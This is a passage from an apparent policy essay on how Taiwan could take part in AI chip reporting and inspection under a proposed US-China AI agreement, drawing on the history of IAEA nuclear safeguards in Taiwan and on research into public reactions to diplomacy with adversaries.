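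The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, came closer to objecting over recognition before the September summit. Its *Xi Comes to Washington* urged the administration not to accept or align itself with China's position, but this meant Beijing's view of Taiwan rather than its place in AI. James Chen, a professor at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA after Shenzhen that Trump had raised Xi's international stature "to unprecedented heights". He was describing two leaders embracing on a red carpet. An incident line between officials, which the public might never see in use, would confer much less prestige. Governments worried about status could therefore keep the line and hold fewer ceremonies.

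### How the public judges leaders who deal with adversaries

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, provides some experimental evidence on the backlash politicians may fear from talking to a rival. In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks described a hypothetical president to Americans, varying whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether he chose a conciliatory policy towards a foreign adversary. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see such a president as a moderate. Hawks had this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

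This suggests that Trump, who combines the talks with tariffs and chip controls, may lose less public approval over them than a president with a softer reputation would. The experiments measured opinions of the American president and his policy, so they do not show whether respondents thought the adversary had gained legitimacy. Conciliation is also a much larger step than agreeing to exchange warnings.

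Polling suggests that most Americans accept contact with hostile states. In a 2008 Gallup poll, when Barack Obama's willingness to meet hostile leaders had become a campaign issue, 67% of Americans thought it was a good idea for the president to meet the leaders of enemy countries, and 59% supported a meeting with Iran's president. These figures are old and do not concern China.

*Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), by Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush, provides better evidence on prestige. It examines visits abroad by 15 leaders from nine countries, comparing more than 32,000 people in 38 host countries whom pollsters interviewed just before or just after a visit began. Approval of the visiting leader's performance rose, especially when the news media covered the visit. Critics are therefore right that a publicised meeting can improve a foreign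 leader's image.

None of these studies tested requests for notification. Researchers could test them by telling one group of respondents that Washington had asked Beijing for notice of AI incidents, a second that it had asked for notice of training runs, and a third that it had asked for nothing. They could then ask respondents in each group whether China's government seemed more legitimate or more powerful, and whether they approved of the president.

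## How could Taiwan take part in AI reporting while its status is disputed?

The United States and China could warn each other of AI incidents without involving Taiwan. They could also announce their training runs without it, since American and Chinese companies carry out nearly all of the largest ones. A register of the world's AI chips would be harder to compile without Taiwan, which produces most of them, according to Scher and colleagues.

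The Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2019. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, has since opened a plant in Arizona. In October 2025 it showed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but plants in Taiwan still did most of the packaging that turns such wafers into finished AI chips. Taiwan's share has probably fallen since 2019, but it is still too large to leave the island out of a count of advanced chips.

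To find hidden chips, inspectors would compare the number of chips factories have made with the number governments have declared or destroyed. Suppose factories made a million AI chips in a year and governments accounted for 950,000. The missing 50,000 would be enough for five clusters of about 9,400 chips, each able to train a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors couldn't calculate that gap without Taiwan's production figures. Beijing would need those figures as much as any other government, because American companies buy a large share of the chips and Taiwanese records would help it check American declarations.

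### Acknowledging and recognising

Beijing holds that Taiwan is a province of China and that its authorities may not act abroad as a government. On that view, Beijing could claim the right to declare Taiwan's factories itself, although it has no officials on the island to count them. Taipei replies that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan and that only the island's elected government can represent it.

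The US position on Taiwan depends on the difference between recognising a claim, which means accepting it in law, and acknowledging it, which means noting that someone makes it. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 had used "acknowledges" in the same way. The Chinese text of 1979 blurs the difference by using *chengren*, the usual Chinese word for "recognise", in both places. American officials told the Senate that only the English wording bound the United States.

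Washington has only acknowledged Beijing's claim to Taiwan, so it can ask Taipei directly for chip data without contradicting anything it has signed. If it had recognised Taiwan as part of the People's Republic, asking Taipei would mean bypassing the lawful government.

The United States makes requests of Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a formally private office that makes agreements with its Taiwanese counterpart, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The Federal Register's *Agreements in Force as of December 31, 2011* (2012) gives the purpose of these agreements as maintaining cultural, commercial and other "unofficial relations" between the two peoples. The agreements can still cover weighty subjects. One on civil nuclear cooperation took effect in 2014.

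### How nuclear inspections survived the loss of recognition

Taiwan's nuclear safeguards began with a 1955 agreement between the United States and the Republic of China, as Taiwan's government still calls itself. The United States sold Taiwan nuclear equipment and material on the condition that it could inspect how Taiwan used them. In September 1964, the two governments transferred responsibility for the inspections to the IAEA.

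A separate agreement followed on 13 October 1969 for a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. According to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), Taiwan had to report the shipments it received, but the supplying state could also report them, alone or jointly with Taipei. When Canada recognised Beijing a year later, this clause would have let it keep reporting shipments to the IAEA without filing a joint report with Taipei.

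Taipei still represented China in the IAEA in September 1971. On 27 September the agency's members elected China to its board for a term lasting until 1973, as *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971) records. On 25 October the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only lawful ones and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president, from the UN and related organisations. The IAEA had earlier cited the Assembly's attitude when it accepted Taipei's delegates, so it could hardly ignore the Assembly's new position. Taiwan had lost its place in the agency by the end of the year.

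Yet on 6 December, six weeks after the UN vote, the head of the IAEA signed a new agreement with the United States and "the Government of the Republic of China". The board had approved the request for it in February, before the vote, which probably helped. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) requires Washington and Taipei to jointly notify the agency when nuclear goods move between them, normally within two weeks of arrival. The agency keeps a list for each government, and neither may use anything on its list for military purposes. Nuclear material from any country goes on Taiwan's list once Taiwan processes it in US-supplied equipment.

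The United States only suspended its own right to inspect listed items. If the IAEA could no longer inspect an item, the item would come off the list and the United States would regain its right to inspect it. Taiwan would therefore have gained little by using its expulsion as an excuse to shut out IAEA inspectors.

Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission describes on its page *IAEA* how the relationship later grew. (The page dates the current agreement to 1964, the date of the agreement it replaced.) Since 1995 a Taiwanese nuclear expert has worked with the IAEA from Taipei's unofficial office in Austria. In 1998 the commission and the IAEA exchanged letters in which Taiwan accepted the measures of the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Beijing signed its own additional protocol that December.

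The inspections are still frequent. *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, a list from the same commission, records 68 person-days of work between January and June 2025. On 2 May, inspectors visited the site of the Canadian reactor, more than 55 years after the agreement that covers it.

Inspection alone did not stop Taiwan from secretly working towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and again in the 1980s. American pressure stopped the work both times. In 1988 the United States had Taiwan shut down the Canadian reactor after a senior Taiwanese scientist revealed the programme to the CIA. Anyone who cites Taiwan as a model for AI should therefore count American pressure as part of it.

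### What the IAEA calls Taiwan, and what Beijing accepts

The IAEA now refers to Taiwan as "Taiwan, China" in its documents. *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2024) explains in a footnote that the agency's relations with the authorities there are "non-governmental" by a decision of its board. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote, followed by a disclaimer about the legal status of any territory. The inspectors' findings thus cover Taiwan, although the agency does not count it among the 191 states.

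The agency took years to settle on this wording. The annual report it sent to the UN General Assembly in 1977 still referred to "China, Republic of". The Secretary-General responded in *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1977) by drawing attention to Resolution 2758 and to a 1972 statement from Beijing, which said that Taipei's adherence to multilateral treaties in China's name since October 1949 was "illegal and null and void".

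That statement plainly covers Taiwan's ratification of the NPT in 1970. Whether it covers the two safeguards agreements is less clear, since one has only two parties and the other three. Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984, and there is little sign that it has tried to end the agency's inspections in Taiwan since then. It had good reason to leave them alone, since they made it harder for Taiwan to build a bomb. Beijing seems to have objected to Taiwan's name and official standing rather than to the sharing of information, much as it did over the UN arms register.

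Beijing now says Resolution 2758 settled that Taiwan belongs to China. Taipei and Washington answer that the resolution decided who represents China and never mentions Taiwan. The United Nations record of the debate gives their reading some support. Belgium, which voted to seat Beijing, said that if Taiwan's representatives had wanted to stay as representatives of a separate state, the Assembly should have debated and settled that question.

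### The proposal for an AI agreement

Scher and colleagues want Taiwan to follow their draft agreement as it follows the NPT, without signing it. They suggest formal arrangements like Taiwan's with the IAEA, a declaration that Taiwan considers itself bound by the agreement's principles, or both. Taiwan would also open its sites to routine and challenge inspections.

The draft's first article allows only parties to own or operate AI chips, or the capacity to make them, where these could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Read literally, it would forbid Taiwan to run its own chip factories unless Taiwan became a party, which Beijing would oppose. A new clause could fix this by treating a territory under equivalent inspection as if it were a party, but the clause would have to name or describe Taiwan, and that wording would be disputed.

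A similar problem arises with the US-Chinese council that would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect it might admit "other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Few places have more leverage over AI than Taiwan, but limiting membership to states would exclude it.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The usual objection to the comparison is that the safeguards agreements predated the problem, so the IAEA only had to continue an existing arrangement, whereas an AI body would have to create one. This is only partly right, because the IAEA signed one of the agreements after the UN vote, and the measures of 1998 were new. But Beijing did not join the agency until 1984, when the inspections were already routine. Under the draft AI agreement, Beijing would be a founder with a veto, so it would have to approve Taiwan's part in advance and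 in public, which is much harder than tolerating an arrangement it inherited.

Chip inspections would also intrude on a far more valuable industry than nuclear inspections do. Taiwan's last working reactor closed in May 2025, and nuclear inspectors now see mostly spent fuel and idle plant. Chips are the island's most important export, and TSMC's customers trust it with their designs. Inspectors could limit the damage by counting finished chips as they leave the packaging plants instead of watching production. But even the totals would be sensitive, because Beijing could use a monthly count of output and stocks to judge how well a blockade was working.

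American supply rights carry over fairly well to AI. Washington claims control over many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, much like the old rule on nuclear material processed in American equipment. But the United States now depends on Taiwan too. In 1971 Taiwan needed American nuclear fuel, and Washington could threaten to withhold it with little harm to itself. Cutting TSMC off from American tools today would also cut off Nvidia's supply of chips.

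The identity of the inspectors may be the hardest problem. The IAEA sends international officials, and its rules let a government object to an individual inspector. The draft AI agreement would use Chinese and American inspectors, so Taipei would have to admit officials of a government that threatens to take the island by force. Even a Taiwanese cabinet willing to accept IAEA inspectors might find it impossible to justify Chinese inspectors to voters.

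### Four routes

| Route | What Beijing would concede | What Taipei would concede | What others would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by chip companies | That firms in Taiwan may report without its permission | Any official role in the reporting | Companies would give up some commercial secrecy |
| Trilateral arrangement with Washington and an AI body | That the body may deal with Taipei directly | Its preferred name, and a vote | Washington would share responsibility for Taiwan's compliance |
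| Unilateral declaration | Very little | Duties without a vote or a promise of anything in return | Parties would relax their rules against non-members |
| Membership under a non-state name | A seat and a vote for Taiwan | Its preferred name, and perhaps the right to join before Beijing | Other members would have to resist pressure to exclude it |

Company reports raise the fewest questions about Taiwan's status. TSMC also has plants in the United States, Japan and mainland China, so it could report its output by factory without listing any states. In a partial precedent, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies in 2021 to volunteer information about a worldwide shortage, and TSMC replied but held back details about individual customers. But a manufacturer may not know where its chips end up. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip made for that firm turned up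 in a processor from Huawei, which American rules barred TSMC from supplying. A foreign inspector also couldn't check the company's books and factories in Taiwan without permission from Taiwan's authorities.

A trilateral arrangement would provide for inspection. The two unofficial offices could sign an agreement on chip reporting, and the AI body could then exchange letters with Taiwan's regulator, as the IAEA did in 1998. Taipei would probably have to accept being called "Taiwan, China" in the body's documents, as it already does in Vienna. In return, it could reasonably ask that no inspectors come from China or the United States, and that the body give its members yearly totals rather than factory records. Beijing would receive less information under these terms, but it would still learn far more about American chip supplies than it knows now.

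Taipei can make a unilateral declaration at any time, without anyone else signing or replying. International law sometimes treats such statements as binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The ruling concerned declarations by states, so if Taipei claimed to be legally bound in the same way, it would also be claiming statehood. A politically binding promise would avoid that argument. Taiwan's commitment to the principles of the NPT rests on its own statements. Its 1971 agreement with the IAEA provides for inspections but contains no pledge to abide by the treaty, although NTI, an American nuclear security group, writes that it does.

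Promising to follow a treaty's rules does not give Taiwan the trading rights of a member. As NTI notes, Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention restricts its parties' trade in certain chemicals with non-parties, and those restrictions apply to Taiwan even if it behaves as a member would. An AI agreement that denied chips to non-parties would put Taiwan in the same position, with much more at stake.

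Membership would give Taiwan the fullest role. The World Trade Organization admits customs territories that run their own foreign trade, whether or not they are states. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. The encyclopedia article *Taiwan and international organizations* lists other names Taiwan uses, including "Chinese Taipei" in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and "Taipei,China" in the Asian Development Bank. An AI body could likewise admit any jurisdiction with AI chip factories or large data centres.

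Beijing accepted those formulas in a friendlier period, and made sure it joined the trade organisation before Taiwan did, but it has since become stricter. Taiwan observed the World Health Organization's yearly assembly as "Chinese Taipei" from 2009 to 2016, under an invitation renewed each year. The invitations stopped after a government that does not endorse Beijing's one-China formula took office in Taipei in May 2016. Voting membership in a body that governs AI would be a much larger concession than observer status at a health assembly, so membership looks the least likely of the four for now.

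Companies could start reporting first, because that requires neither a treaty nor an agreed name for Taiwan. If governments later wanted verifiable limits on chips, they would need inspectors in Taiwan. Of the other routes, only the trilateral arrangement has a working precedent for such inspections. Incident warnings require none of these steps, because Taiwan could read a public notice that wasn't addressed to it.
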